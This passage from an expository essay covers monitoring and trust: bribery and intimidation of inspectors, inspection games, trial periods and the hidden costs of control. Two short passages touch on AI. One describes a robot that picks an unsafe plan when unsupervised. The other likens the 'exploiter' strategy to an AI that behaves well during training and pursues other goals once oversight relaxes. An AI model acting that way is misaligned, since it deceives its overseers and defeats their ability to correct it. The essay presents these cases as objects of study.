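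A council could make these deals harder by keeping inspectors' pay secret. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) consider a monitor who loses his pay if his employer catches him in a false report. "Pay" here means what he earns above what he could get elsewhere. Suppose a contractor saves $50 by installing dangerous wiring but loses $100 if the inspector reports it, and the council catches half of all false reports. An inspector then accepts any bribe worth more than half his pay. If every inspector gets $100, a successful bribe must be at least $50, which uses up everything the contractor saved.

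The council could instead pay half of its inspectors $100 and the other half nothing extra, without letting contractors know which are which. A $50 bribe still persuades every inspector but uses up the contractor's savings. A tiny bribe persuades only the inspectors who get nothing extra. The others report the contractor, and his average loss of $50 again cancels his savings. The council gets the same deterrence for an average of $50 per inspector. In Ortner and Chassang's model, the best spread of pay lowers this average to about $31.

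Their real-world example is Operation Ampscam in New York City, in which police posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who might be talking to a police officer can't be sure a small bribe will work.

Random pay can also backfire. Inspectors already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, and contractors can't see this. Ortner and Chassang show that for some patterns of these differences, secretly varying pay makes cheating more attractive, so the council should pay every inspector the same. The scheme also fails if inspectors can prove what they earn, since a contractor could ask to see a payslip before offering a bribe.

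### Threats

A dishonest official can silence a monitor by threatening her, without paying her anything. Suppose the head of a building department takes bribes, and a clerk knows about it. If the council investigates only when she complains, he will know from any investigation that she complained. He can threaten to ruin her career if investigators ever arrive. If she believes him, she keeps quiet, no investigators come, and he never has to carry out the threat.

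*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) addresses this problem and recommends that the council tie its investigations less closely to complaints. The council should investigate some departments where nobody has complained, and it may do best to ignore some complaints. When investigators arrive, the clerk can then plausibly deny that she prompted the visit.

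This deniability weakens the threat, because the clerk may now suffer even if she stays quiet. It also makes the threat harder on her boss, who must sometimes punish her for an investigation she didn't cause, and punishing her hurts him too. With the payoffs that Chassang and Padró i Miquel use for illustration, the best policy is to investigate after half of all complaints and in about 5 per cent of cases without one. If the council investigated every complaint, it would have to investigate about 10 per cent of the other cases to protect the clerk equally well. Half as many investigations are enough to deter the boss, and the extra ones would fall on honest departments.

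A lack of complaints is hard to interpret, because the officials may be honest or the clerks may be frightened. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite an early study of eBay in which 99.1 per cent of feedback was positive, which they attribute to fear of retaliation, although many of the sales presumably went well. They suggest that a council first make it safe enough for clerks to complain, and then raise both rates of investigation by the same proportion. An investigation then reveals no more about who complained than it did before, so in their model a change in complaints means some officials have changed their behaviour.

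The same protection helps clerks who lie, because someone with a grudge against an honest boss can also deny having complained. If investigations harm honest officials, investigating more of them without complaints makes honesty less worthwhile, and in the model, corruption can rise as a result. The policy works best when most informants have no wish to harm honest people and an investigation does little damage to an innocent person.

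### Whether someone has to care about the truth

In *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, Strulovici (2020) asks whether societies can learn facts from "non-ethical" people, who don't care what the facts are. One example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Strulovici assumes that their employer can set any rewards and punishments it likes and will always carry them out.

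He begins with a drug test in sport. An athlete gives two blood samples. If the first tests positive, another laboratory tests the second. Testing uses up a sample, so nobody can contradict the second laboratory. It can clear the athlete as a favour to the sport's governing body, or condemn him for the publicity. If it doesn't care either way, it can make up a result to save the cost of the test. The first laboratory knows this. Its employer can reward it for agreeing with the second laboratory, but the second laboratory's report doesn't depend on the blood, so the first has no reason to test its sample either.

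Adding samples doesn't help as long as their number is limited. With a thousand samples, someone must eventually face the problem of the last two if testing continues, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier laboratory, back to the first. Strulovici points out the paradox that learning fails because the evidence would eventually run out, yet it never runs out because nobody tests honestly.

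The argument doesn't apply to evidence that people can check as often as they like, such as a mathematical proof or a measurement of the electron's mass. Strulovici shows that in these cases, suitable rewards can make selfish investigators honest. Each investigator earns more if later findings support their report, and earns the most for a surprising report that turns out to be right.

The householder's roof is more like the proof, since another surveyor can inspect it again later, while the foundation trench is more like the blood sample, because nobody can inspect it once the concrete is in. But Strulovici's result requires that the truth never comes out in some other way, and bad foundations may crack the walls. That possibility helps keep the surveyor honest only if the crack would appear while he still has something to lose and he couldn't blame it on the weather.

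People can also hide or destroy evidence deliberately. Strulovici discusses the Reichstag fire of 1933, which the Nazis blamed on communists and used to justify suspending civil liberties. The Nazis beheaded the man convicted of starting it, and all but one of the stormtroopers later suspected of involvement died in a purge in 1934. After the war, a leading historian of the fire argued that the convicted man had acted alone. An affidavit contradicting this turned up in the historian's files after his death.

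One way to replace a trusted monitor is to have several people investigate at the same time and pay them if they agree. Two laboratories could each test a sample and send in their results without speaking to each other. But they could also agree in advance to always report a positive result, and whoever collects the reports could help them, so someone would have to watch the collector.

Another solution is to find someone who does care about the truth, and Strulovici shows that even a small chance of honesty can be enough. If everyone knows that the second laboratory is honest, its result can be used to reward or punish the first, which then has a selfish reason to run the test. If there is only a one in ten chance that the second laboratory is honest, this may still work with rewards and punishments about ten times larger. *Social interaction and epistemology in information elicitation*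 looks at a related possibility, that most people report honestly in a society where only a minority are honest by nature.

The first laboratory's behaviour depends on what it believes about the second. If it wrongly believes that the second laboratory is honest, it will test its own sample properly, though the second laboratory will still lie, and it has no reason to test anything if it mistakes an honest laboratory for a corrupt one. Strulovici concludes that cynicism about institutions can do harm, because people who expect every later check to be worthless stop doing honest work. But that harm is a poor reason to tell the public that a corrupt laboratory is honest, since the athletes whom the laboratory wrongly condemns will still lose their medals.

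All of these schemes also depend on someone to run them. Only Ann knows whether she took money from the till, so when Bob correctly reports that nothing is missing, she could claim she had taken $20 and keep his wage. She could leave a sealed note with a friend each evening, but then Bob would have to trust the friend. Ortner and Chassang's scheme needs a council that keeps its pay scales secret, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel's needs one that actually investigates departments nobody has complained about.

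Some schemes need less of this trust than others. If nobody can verify what the employer told Friday, Rahman suggests asking Friday whether he worked. In a version with a second worker, Saturday, all payments are between Robinson and the two workers, so the employer gains nothing by lying about her instructions. Rahman concludes that nobody needs to monitor her. But she gains nothing by telling the truth either, so a small payment from Robinson might persuade her to tell him the answer. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest having the survey scramble some of the clerks' answers as it collects them, so that even the council doesn't know who really complained, but the clerks then have to trust whoever designed the survey.

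This is still easier than trusting a monitor with everything. Bob has to trust Ann about what she took from the till, but she doesn't have to trust him to be conscientious. So incentives reduce how much people have to trust each other, and they work best where somebody can check the work again. A householder could pay one surveyor to inspect his roof and tell him that another may follow. For the trench, he would do better to find a surveyor who would be ashamed to sign for something he hadn't looked at.

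## When to leave an agent unwatched and when to add a monitor

Even a trustworthy monitor costs money to run, and some agents don't need one. An operator has to decide first whether to use the agent at all, and then whether to add a monitor to check its work.

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, compared trusting someone to placing a bet. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner phoned the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon to ask for £200,000 within half an hour. A shipyard in Amsterdam wouldn't release his ship without the money, and a weekend in the yard would have cost him at least £20,000. The manager had nothing in writing, but he sent a telex to a bank in Amsterdam. Within minutes, that bank promised the yard the money because Hambros had asked it to.

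Coleman thought that a truster, like a gambler, needs to know only how much he could win, how much he could lose and how likely he is to win.

### The chance at which trusting pays

Call the chance of good conduct p, the gain from it G, and the loss from bad conduct L. On average, trusting is worth pG − (1 − p)L. Someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk should trust when this is above zero, which happens when p/(1 − p) is greater than L/G. Coleman states the condition in that form. Solving it for p gives the lowest chance at which trusting pays:

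p > L / (L + G)

Suppose that good work would leave the householder £10,000 better off after he has paid the builder, and bad work would leave him £40,000 worse off. He puts the chance of good work at 0.9. Hiring her without a surveyor is worth 0.9 × £10,000 − 0.1 × £40,000, or £5,000. For him to gain on average, the chance of good work has to be above 40,000/50,000, or 0.80. If she did good work only three times out of four, hiring her without a surveyor would lose him £2,500 on average.

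Hambros can rely on averages more than the householder can, because it lends to hundreds of shipowners and can absorb a few bad loans. The householder will build only one extension in his life, so if losing £40,000 would ruin him, he should want a chance well above 0.80.

The householder also needs some basis for his estimate of 0.9. Coleman observes that the chance of good conduct is often the figure people know least about, and that they look for information to move their estimate away from the point where the decision could go either way. For the householder that point is 0.80, and information is worth most to him there. Knowing for certain, before he hired her, how the job would turn out would be worth up to £8,000 to him. At 0.9 it would be worth £4,000, and at 0.99 only £400, because he would hire her anyway and would avoid one bad job in a hundred.

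The economist Oliver Williamson argued that a decision based on this kind of calculation is not trust, but the householder can use the condition whether he trusts the builder or only relies on her.

### What a surveyor adds

Coleman's condition compares hiring the builder with doing nothing. The economist Harvey James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objected that people who don't trust someone rarely just walk away. They can insure themselves, go to court or check the work. In his model, an employer chooses between trusting a worker and paying to watch him, so trusting has to be better than watching, not just better than doing nothing.

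Suppose a surveyor charges £1,000. He catches 80 per cent of bad work early enough to cut the loss from £40,000 to £5,000. He also wrongly objects to 5 per cent of good work, and each false alarm costs the householder £4,000 in delays and needless digging.

- If the work is good, it is worth £10,000 − 0.05 × £4,000, or £9,800.
- If the work is bad, the average loss is 0.8 × £5,000 + 0.2 × £40,000, or £12,000.
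- With a 0.9 chance of good work, hiring both of them is worth 0.9 × £9,800 − 0.1 × £12,000 − £1,000, or £6,620.

The surveyor therefore adds £1,620 to the £5,000 the householder could expect without him. He also makes it worthwhile to hire less reliable builders, since the lowest acceptable chance of good work falls from 0.80 to about 0.60.

| Chance of good work | Value of hiring her unwatched | Value with a surveyor | Best choice |
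|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −£15,000 | −£2,100 | Don't hire |
| 0.70 | −£5,000 | £2,260 | Hire with a surveyor |
| 0.90 | £5,000 | £6,620 | Hire with a surveyor |
| 0.98 | £9,000 | £8,364 | Hire unwatched |

When the builder's chance of good work is above about 0.96, the surveyor finds so little bad work that his fee and false alarms cost more than he saves. This is a reason to leave a very good builder alone even if she wouldn't mind being checked. These figures ignore any effect the surveyor has on her motivation. If checking lowered her chance of good work from 0.9 to about 0.83, it would cancel his benefit.

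Between 0.60 and 0.80, the builder gets the job only because someone will check the work. Adding a monitor can therefore give a chance to people nobody would otherwise try. Coleman reports that nearly all of about a hundred instrument makers around Nuremberg had stopped training apprentices after painful experiences, and were letting their crafts die with them. An instrument maker who takes no apprentices can't learn whether the next one would have been good. If he had a cheap way to find out early who would complete the training, he might risk taking one.

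### How far to trust the surveyor

The surveyor may be dishonest and pass everything, perhaps because the builder has bribed him. He then costs £1,000 and saves nothing, so hiring both is worth £4,000. If the surveyor is honest, hiring both is worth £6,620. If the chance that he is honest is h, the average is £4,000 + £2,620h, which is more than the £5,000 from hiring the builder alone when h is above about 0.38.

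This is a much lower standard than the builder has to meet. A householder who thinks his surveyor is more likely to be corrupt than honest may still benefit from hiring him, as long as he doesn't take a clean report as proof of good work. The dishonest surveyor does limited harm because he only fails to prevent a loss that the householder was already risking. A dishonest surveyor who condemned everything, perhaps to find repair work for a friend, would do slightly more harm, so hiring him would be worthwhile only if the chance that he was honest were above about 0.40.

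The better the builder, the more likely the surveyor must be to be honest for hiring him to be worthwhile. If she has a 0.95 chance of doing good work, an honest surveyor saves little more than his fee, so his chance of being honest must be at least about 0.83. If her chance is 0.80, about 0.18 is enough for him. So Shapiro is right that a monitor also needs to be trusted, but how much depends on the agent he is watching.

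The surveyor may have caught 80 per cent of bad work over his career, but his value to the householder depends on how often he catches *this* builder's bad work, which may be less often. He and the builder may have learned the same wrong rule about clay soils at the same college, or he may ask her about the ground instead of digging a hole himself. In the worst case he misses all her bad work, but still charges his fee and raises false alarms about good work. He then costs the householder £1,180, and hiring both of them is worth £3,820.

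Most cases are less extreme. With this builder, the surveyor is worth having if he catches more than about 34 per cent of her bad work. If he catches 80 per cent of the faults that don't fool them both, he is worth having as long as no more than about 58 per cent of her bad jobs involve faults that do. The householder can't easily measure that share, even from a long list of faults the surveyor has found in other builders' work. He would do better to choose a surveyor who learned the trade somewhere else and makes his own measurements.

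A second surveyor is rarely worth the money. Suppose he is as good as the first, also charges £1,000 and makes his mistakes independently. The first leaves a 2 per cent chance that bad work gets through. The second would catch it in four fifths of those cases, which saves the householder £560 on average. The householder can therefore stop at one surveyor without solving the regress of monitors, because even a perfectly honest second one would cost more than he saved. If the householder had serious doubts about the first surveyor, or far more to lose, a second might be worth paying for.

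Coleman describes another kind of third party, the guarantor. An adviser who recommends the wrong person loses some of his reputation, whereas a guarantor loses money. The Amsterdam bank didn't need to know anything about the shipowner, because Hambros would owe it £200,000 if he defaulted.

A builders' association could also protect the householder by promising to pay £30,000 of his loss if the builder's work is bad. If it thought her chance of good work was 0.9, it would have to charge at least £3,000 to break even, and he would gain nothing on average. But it may have known her for years and put the chance at 0.98, so that £600 would cover its expected costs. If it charged £1,000, hiring her with the guarantee would be worth £7,000 by his own estimate, which is more than the surveyor offers. The low price is also evidence that she is better than he thought. He still needs to know that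 the association can pay, and if the work is bad, he will have to live with the cracks until it pays.

### When the agent expects to be watched sometimes

So far we have treated the builder's 0.9 as fixed. But an agent may work harder when she expects a visit, and a monitor may visit less when he expects good work. Game theorists study this with the inspection game. *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2015) takes the game from a standard textbook.

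An employer must pay a worker a wage of 100 unless the employer inspects and finds the worker shirking. Working costs the worker 30 in effort, and inspecting costs the employer 20. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice.

They can't settle into a fixed routine. If the employer always inspects, the worker always works, so the employer is wasting his money. If he stops inspecting, the worker stops working, and he has to start again. In the only equilibrium, both of them act unpredictably, with frequencies that leave the other with no better option:

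- A worker who works gets 100 − 30 = 70. One who shirks gets 100 unless the employer inspects. The two are equal when the employer inspects 30 per cent of the time.
- An inspection costs 20 and saves a wage of 100 if the worker is shirking. The employer breaks even on inspections when the worker shirks 20 per cent of the time.

The inspection rate is thus the effort cost divided by the wage, and the shirking rate is the inspection cost divided by the wage. This has a strange consequence. Suppose the work becomes so unpleasant that it costs the worker 60. One would expect more shirking, but the equilibrium rate of shirking stays at 20 per cent and the inspection rate doubles:

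| Change | Inspection rate | Shirking rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% |
| Effort cost rises from 30 to 60 | 60% | 20% |
| Inspection cost rises from 20 to 40 | 30% | 40% |
| Wage rises from 100 to 200 | 15% | 10% |

At the old rate of inspection, a worker who faced the greater temptation would shirk every day. The employer would respond by inspecting more, until shirking was no longer the better choice. At that point the worker does equally well by working or shirking, so the employer's costs, rather than his own, determine how often he shirks. If he shirked less than 20 per cent of the time, inspections would lose money and the employer would cut them, and if he shirked more than that, the employer would inspect every day.

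Many inspectors in a trade therefore don't show that its workers are unusually dishonest, since the workers may just face larger temptations. The game also suggests that making inspections cheaper would reduce shirking, and that halving their cost would halve it.

Suppose a day's work is worth 200 to the employer. If the worker always worked and nobody inspected, the employer would make 100 a day and the worker 70. In equilibrium the worker still gets 70, but the employer gets only 60. He would do much better if he could commit to inspecting slightly more than 30 per cent of the time, because the worker would then always work and the inspections would cost only a little over 6 a day. But once he knows the worker is working, he is tempted to skip the inspections. He could solve this problem by hiring a supervisor like Strausz's, whose pay depends on checking.

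Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019), in *To Monitor Or Not*, apply the idea to a robot that works for several supervisors. It can follow a demanding plan that all of them would consider safe, or an easier one that some of them would stop. A supervisor can check the plan beforehand, watch the robot carry it out, or do neither. Even if the robot would choose the easier plan whenever nobody was going to look, its supervisor can keep it to the safe one by looking only part of the time. The researchers reject the ordinary equilibrium because the robot would sometimes take the risky plan. Few people would accept an unsafe machine one day in five, though an employer may put up with a lazy worker that often.

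### What people do in inspection games

Laboratory experiments with these games partly support the strange prediction. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play for money. Half of them could steal from each other, and the other half could pay to inspect them and earn a reward for each theft they caught. In equilibrium, raising the fine for theft from 6 points to 25 should have left theft at 50 per cent and cut inspections from 83 per cent to 20 per cent.

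With the larger fine, inspections fell by less than predicted, and theft fell too. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they aren't as strategic as the theory requires. The thieves responded to the fine as most people would expect, without working out that the inspectors would relax. Inspections also didn't fall enough to make theft as attractive as before.

*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) changed the inspectors' incentives in an experiment with 200 people. Larger rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as the theory predicts. They also led to more inspections, although in equilibrium the inspection rate should depend only on the thieves' payoffs. Making inspection more worthwhile is therefore the safest practical advice from the inspection game, because it reduces misconduct both in theory and in experiment.

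Nosenzo and colleagues studied employers and workers who played together repeatedly. In the equilibrium for a single round, employers would inspect 75 per cent of the time and workers would shirk just as often. Employers actually inspected 70 per cent of the time, but workers shirked only 46 per cent.

Even when an employer and a worker know each other, the worker has nothing to gain from a better arrangement in which he always works and the employer never inspects. In the example above, he earns 70 a day whether or not the employer trusts him. If he shirks once, he gets 100 that day and loses nothing afterwards, so the threat to start inspecting again doesn't deter him.

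The employer therefore has to make trust valuable to the worker. Nosenzo and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which the employer never inspects and lets the worker shirk periodically, say every tenth day. If the worker shirks on any other day, the employer resumes inspections.

Bonuses can also reduce shirking. In some versions of the experiment, employers could reward or punish workers after seeing how the round had gone. When employers had to inspect first, both rewards and punishments cut shirking to 29 per cent. When they could give rewards without inspecting, shirking fell to 15 per cent, but removing the inspection requirement did not make punishments more effective. Employers who could both reward and punish mainly used rewards.

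These results depend on how much a reward was worth to the worker compared with what the employer gave up. Each point that an employer gave up was worth three to the worker. In sessions where employers had to inspect first and the ratio was only one to one, neither rewards nor punishments made a significant difference. An ordinary cash bonus is worth no more to a builder than it costs her client, but thanking her publicly may require almost nothing of him and bring her two more jobs.

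### Checking less once someone has earned it

Most people watch a new builder closely, then look in only occasionally once the first few jobs have gone well, without calculating how often to inspect. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) examine how well this habit performs against others. They define trust as reduced monitoring, as Taddeo does, so that an observer can measure it without knowing what anyone thinks or feels.

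In the model, pairs of players meet for about fifty rounds, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator earns more than 1, and the cooperator loses something. A player must pay to learn whether the other cooperated (0.25 a round in the main examples), just as a buyer may have to spend an afternoon finding out whether a watch is genuine.

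Five strategies compete:

- Some players always cooperate and never check.
- Others always defect and never check.
- Tit-for-tat players begin by cooperating and then copy the other player's last move, so they have to check every round.
- Trusters begin like tit-for-tat players. Once they have seen three more cooperative moves than defections, they simply cooperate and check one round in four, at random. If a check reveals a defection, they go back to tit-for-tat for good.
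- Exploiters cooperate until a truster would have relaxed, and then always defect.

Two trusters earn about 46 points each over fifty rounds, while two tit-for-tat players earn 37.5 each because they lose points on a check every round. If defecting against a cooperator earns 1.5 points, an exploiter who meets a truster ends up with only about 8, because a check catches him after about four rounds. He would have earned far more by cooperating throughout.

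The truster also does badly in that meeting, finishing about 10 points down if she loses 0.5 points each round she is cheated. Most of the loss comes from continuing to check on someone who has already betrayed her. A householder would dismiss the builder instead, so exploiters probably do less damage where people can leave than they do in the model.

Perret and colleagues then let the strategies spread through a population of a hundred. Players tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally someone tries a different strategy at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, trusters are the most common type when checking deducts a moderate amount from a player's payoff. When it deducts little, tit-for-tat does well, and when it deducts a very large amount, permanent defectors take over, though many trusters survive. Across the whole range of deductions studied, players cooperate more when trusters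 and exploiters are among the available types.

Trusters are also common in games with less temptation to cheat, but checking less adds little to cooperation there. In a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, like two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Once a group has learned to cooperate, people who never check do best, since nobody gains by cheating them.

This changes when players sometimes make mistakes. Two tit-for-tat players can retaliate against each other for a long time after one defects by accident. A truster usually misses the accident because she isn't checking, so the two keep cooperating. With mistakes, trusters increase cooperation even in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, they help most when players make mistakes in 2 or 3 per cent of rounds. Similarly, a householder who checks on her builder every hour will see every crooked brick,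 and may start arguments even about those he would have fixed by the end of the day.

How often a truster should check depends on how tempting it is to exploit trust. Perret and colleagues also tried trusters who check one round in twenty-five. This increased cooperation in the milder games but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above, an exploiter would earn about 34 points from such a truster instead of 8, though that is still less than the roughly 49 that two such trusters earn together.

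The exploiters in the model are also fairly crude, because they defect in every round once they start. A builder who cut a corner on one job in twenty would be much harder to tell from one who makes honest mistakes, and she would benefit from the same inattention that lets accidents go unpunished. Perret and colleagues suggest studying more complex deceivers in later work. They also compare their exploiter to an AI system that behaves well during training and pursues other goals once its developers relax their oversight.

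### Trial periods

The exploiter always passes the truster's opening test, because he behaves well for exactly as long as it lasts.

*How often should you open the door?* (Ichino and Muehlheusser, 2003) finds the same weakness in probation at work. It divides workers into good ones, who always make an effort, and bad ones, who shirk when they can get away with it. An employer can dismiss a worker easily during probation but not afterwards. If he watches constantly, the bad workers behave exactly like the good ones until their jobs are safe. Even if watching costs him nothing, he does better to check at random, so that some of the bad workers shirk and reveal themselves.

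Suppose that keeping the job is worth 200 to a bad worker, and that shirking during probation would save him effort worth between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. If the employer checks at least half the time, a shirker can expect to lose at least 100, so nobody shirks and the employer learns nothing about who is bad. If the employer checks a quarter of the time, half of the bad workers shirk and he catches a quarter of those, or one in eight of all bad workers. If he checks a tenth of the time, more of them shirk, but he catches only about one in twelve. Checking a quarter of the time catches the most bad workers, but seven in eight still get through.

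This advice assumes that shirking during probation does little harm. A restaurant can leave a new waiter alone on a quiet Tuesday to see what he does, but a householder shouldn't leave a new builder alone to lay the foundations of a house. The householder could have the builder start with a garden wall and visit at irregular times.

There is some evidence that both kinds of worker exist. Ichino and Muehlheusser cite an earlier study of new employees at a large Italian bank, 42 per cent of whom were never absent during or after their probation. Among the others, absences rose on average once probation ended. They also cite a field experiment in which an employer varied how often it checked its staff. Many shirked more when it checked less, but a significant proportion didn't. If such people are reasonably common, an employer may gain more by finding them than by watching everyone else.

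### Choosing good agents or punishing bad ones

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, makes this case for politics. Demands for more accountability usually assume that politicians and their voters want different things, so voters must watch politicians and threaten to remove them. She calls this the sanctions model. In the selection model, voters look for a representative who already wants what they want and has a verifiable reputation for honesty and competence. They spend relatively little effort watching her once she is elected. They still expect her to explain and discuss her decisions, but not because they are looking for a reason to punish her.

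Mansbridge argues that the more likely agents are to share the truster's aims, the more he should spend on choosing one and the less on watching her afterwards. The householder can test this with his £1,000. He could spend it on choosing his builder more carefully, by visiting her old jobs or paying someone who knows the trade to ask around. Each extra percentage point in the chance of good work is worth £500 to him. Careful choice beats the surveyor if it raises that chance from 0.9 to more than about 0.95. The surveyor would then add almost nothing, so he has little reason to pay for both.

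Whether he can find such a builder depends on who is available. James's model accounts for this by separating how honest people are in general from what the employer learns about a particular person. Suppose 90 per cent of good builders and 10 per cent of bad ones have good references. In a town where 60 per cent of builders are good, a builder with good references has about a 0.93 chance of being good, and the householder can hire her unwatched. In a town where only 30 per cent are good, that chance falls to 0.79, just below 0.80, so he needs the surveyor.

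James presents his condition for reliable trusting as an advance on Coleman's. Apart from how he counts the losses, it amounts to Coleman's condition after the truster has updated the probability based on what he has learned about the agent. But it does explain why an employer might reasonably trust one person from a bad neighbourhood and watch another from a good one.

Mansbridge argues that selection works best when agents must act flexibly, face decisions that nobody can predict, and are hard to monitor. A voter in March can't say what her representative should do about a bank failure in October, and she may never find out what was said in committee. Sanctions don't help her much, because she doesn't know what to ask for and can't see whether she got it. The builder who finds soft ground in her trench is in a similar position to the representative.

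For sanctions to work, the truster must also be able to see the conduct or at least the results, the penalty must matter to the agent, and the truster must be willing to impose it when the time comes. The political scientist James Fearon showed in a 1999 essay why voters may not be willing. On election day, a voter can only decide who governs next. If all politicians are equally selfish, she loses nothing by throwing out one who performed badly. But if they differ, she will want to keep a well-motivated one after a bad year and may remove a scoundrel after a good one, which weakens the threat of removal for bad performance.

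Selection can fail too, because bad candidates have every reason to look like good ones. It also depends on motives staying the same. A representative who shared her voters' aims at thirty-five may have different ones by fifty, and voters who have stopped watching will be slow to notice. Mansbridge accepts that in practice the two kinds of motivation are always mixed. An honest representative usually also wants to keep her seat, and a householder who chooses a builder for her conscience can still withhold the final payment until the roof has been through a storm.

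Because the motives are mixed, good conduct under threat doesn't show which of them produced it. A politician who wins every election comfortably is a danger on the sanctions model, since she has little reason to fear her voters, but on the selection model she may keep winning because they chose well the first time. Her conduct in a final term under a term limit is more informative, because voters can no longer punish her. If she works as hard as before, fear of losing her seat probably wasn't what kept her honest, unless she is hoping for another job.

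## What being watched does to the agent's conduct

A surveyor's visits might make the builder more careful, or annoy her so much that she does worse work. The calculations that favoured hiring him included neither effect. Economists and psychologists have long disagreed about which to expect, and have tested the question on students, chief executives, telephone fundraisers and minibus drivers.

### Why watching might help or harm

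The simplest theory is deterrence, which holds that people cheat when they expect to gain more than they risk losing, and that more checking raises the risk. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) calls someone who reasons this way a "rational cheater". Participants in laboratory experiments often behave like this. In the experiment in *Can Agents Be Trusted?* (Wachsman, 2011), a principal chose whether to pay for monitoring, which raised the chance of catching a cheating agent, and the agent then chose whether to cheat. Cheating was common, but most agents stayed honest when monitored. Agents also cheated more when the instructions used neutral terms, so the risk of getting caught wasn't all that mattered to them.

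The economist Bruno Frey argued that control can also "crowd out" a person's own wish to do well. *The Domains of Loyalty*, DeMott's article on the law of loyalty, summarises his work. People do many things because they enjoy them or think them right, and an outside reward or command can weaken that motive. A builder who takes pride in her foundations might, after enough inspections, start working to satisfy the inspector and take less care over anything he doesn't check. Frey expected little crowding out in impersonal dealings, such as buying bread in a supermarket. He also thought that control could strengthen people's own motives if they saw it as supportive.

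A third theory is that agents respond to what they infer from the control about the truster's opinion of them. A builder who learns that her client has hired a surveyor may conclude that he thinks she is a cheat, and stop doing him favours. On this account, she may do less for this client even if she likes building as much as ever.

In 2007 the economist Dirk Sliwka suggested that control also affects what agents believe about other people. Some workers are always honest and some are always selfish, but others do what they think most people do. An employer usually knows more than a new recruit about how the staff behave. A recruit who finds the stationery cupboard open may therefore infer that his colleagues are honest. If he finds it locked, he may infer that they steal, and start taking pens home himself.

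Watching may help an honest agent prove that she is honest. If a wall cracks, a surveyor who saw the builder mix the mortar correctly gives her a better defence than her own word. But people who watch someone behave well may think she did so because she was watched. In a 1958 experiment by the psychologist Lloyd Strickland, participants supervised two fictitious subordinates who did similar work, and they put more trust in the one they had monitored less. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found a similar effect with binding contracts, where people attributed their partner's cooperation to the contract.

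These theories disagree about cases where the client didn't choose the monitoring. If an insurer requires cameras on every building site, they should deter a dishonest builder just as well as cameras her client chose to install. But they don't reflect the client's opinion of her, so they shouldn't offend her.

### A minimum that can backfire

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006). In its laboratory game, an agent decides how much to do for a principal, who can first either impose a minimum or leave the choice free. A purely selfish agent does exactly the minimum if there is one and nothing otherwise, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose one.

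Most agents did less for a principal who imposed a minimum. When asked how they felt about the minimum, most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. The effect on the principal's earnings didn't consistently rise or fall as the minimum increased.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose selfish agents give nothing when left free, and the others give 30 points. If the principal imposes any minimum, the others resent it and give only 20. If 40 per cent of agents are selfish, the principal receives these amounts:

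| Minimum | Selfish agents give | Other agents give | Average | Share of selfish agents above which the minimum pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 18 | – |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 14 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 1/2 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1/3 |

A low minimum causes as much resentment as a high one but gets very little out of the selfish agents, whereas a high minimum gets enough out of them to make up for the resentment. If s is the share of selfish agents, m the minimum and d the drop in what the others give, the minimum leaves the truster better off when s is above d/(m + d). A truster who has to control people may therefore do better to set a high minimum.

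Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, found that d was usually smaller than the original experiment suggested. They ran the low and medium versions of the game four more times, with 476 students. Agents again gave less when controlled, but the loss was usually smaller than what the principal gained from controlling the selfish ones. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

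Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors also asked their students how motivated they would be in imaginary jobs with and without control. The answers closely matched those in the original study, so students who objected to control in an imaginary job mostly put up with it when real money was at stake. To find out why, the researchers ran the game with 228 more people and paid everyone a flat fee whatever they chose. In this version, the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed its benefits.

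So surveys probably exaggerate how badly people will react to checks. But some jobs outside the laboratory also pay a flat amount. A salaried teacher earns the same whether or not she stays late to help a pupil, so she can resent a new inspection regime without losing pay. A builder who depends on recommendations has much more to lose if he lets resentment affect his work.

All these experiments test a rule that removes some of the agent's options, such as a contract that requires at least twelve bags of cement. The rule works whether or not anybody is looking. A surveyor leaves the builder free to use eight bags, but tells the householder if she does. The builder may find the surveyor more or less insulting than the rule, and we can't learn which from experiments with minimums.

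### A threat held in reserve

The economist Matthias Sutter claims in the subtitle of *A Little Accountability Goes a Long Way*, a chapter of *Behavioral Economics for Leaders*, that trust works best when monitoring is possible but not used. He describes his own jobs at universities and research institutes, where his contracts fixed how much he taught but not how well, and left his research to him. Every so often he had to account for the past few years in an evaluation. These evaluations never felt like supervision to him, and he thought his employers had a legitimate interest in how he used his freedom.

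The evaluations in this example did take place, though, so his employers used their power to check. They used it rarely and after the fact, much as Baier thought a truster should.

*The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* (Fehr and List, 2002) reports an experiment that fits the subtitle better. The participants were 126 students at the University of Costa Rica and 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills attending an industry conference. The executives played for ten times as much money per point as the students, so that they would take the game seriously.

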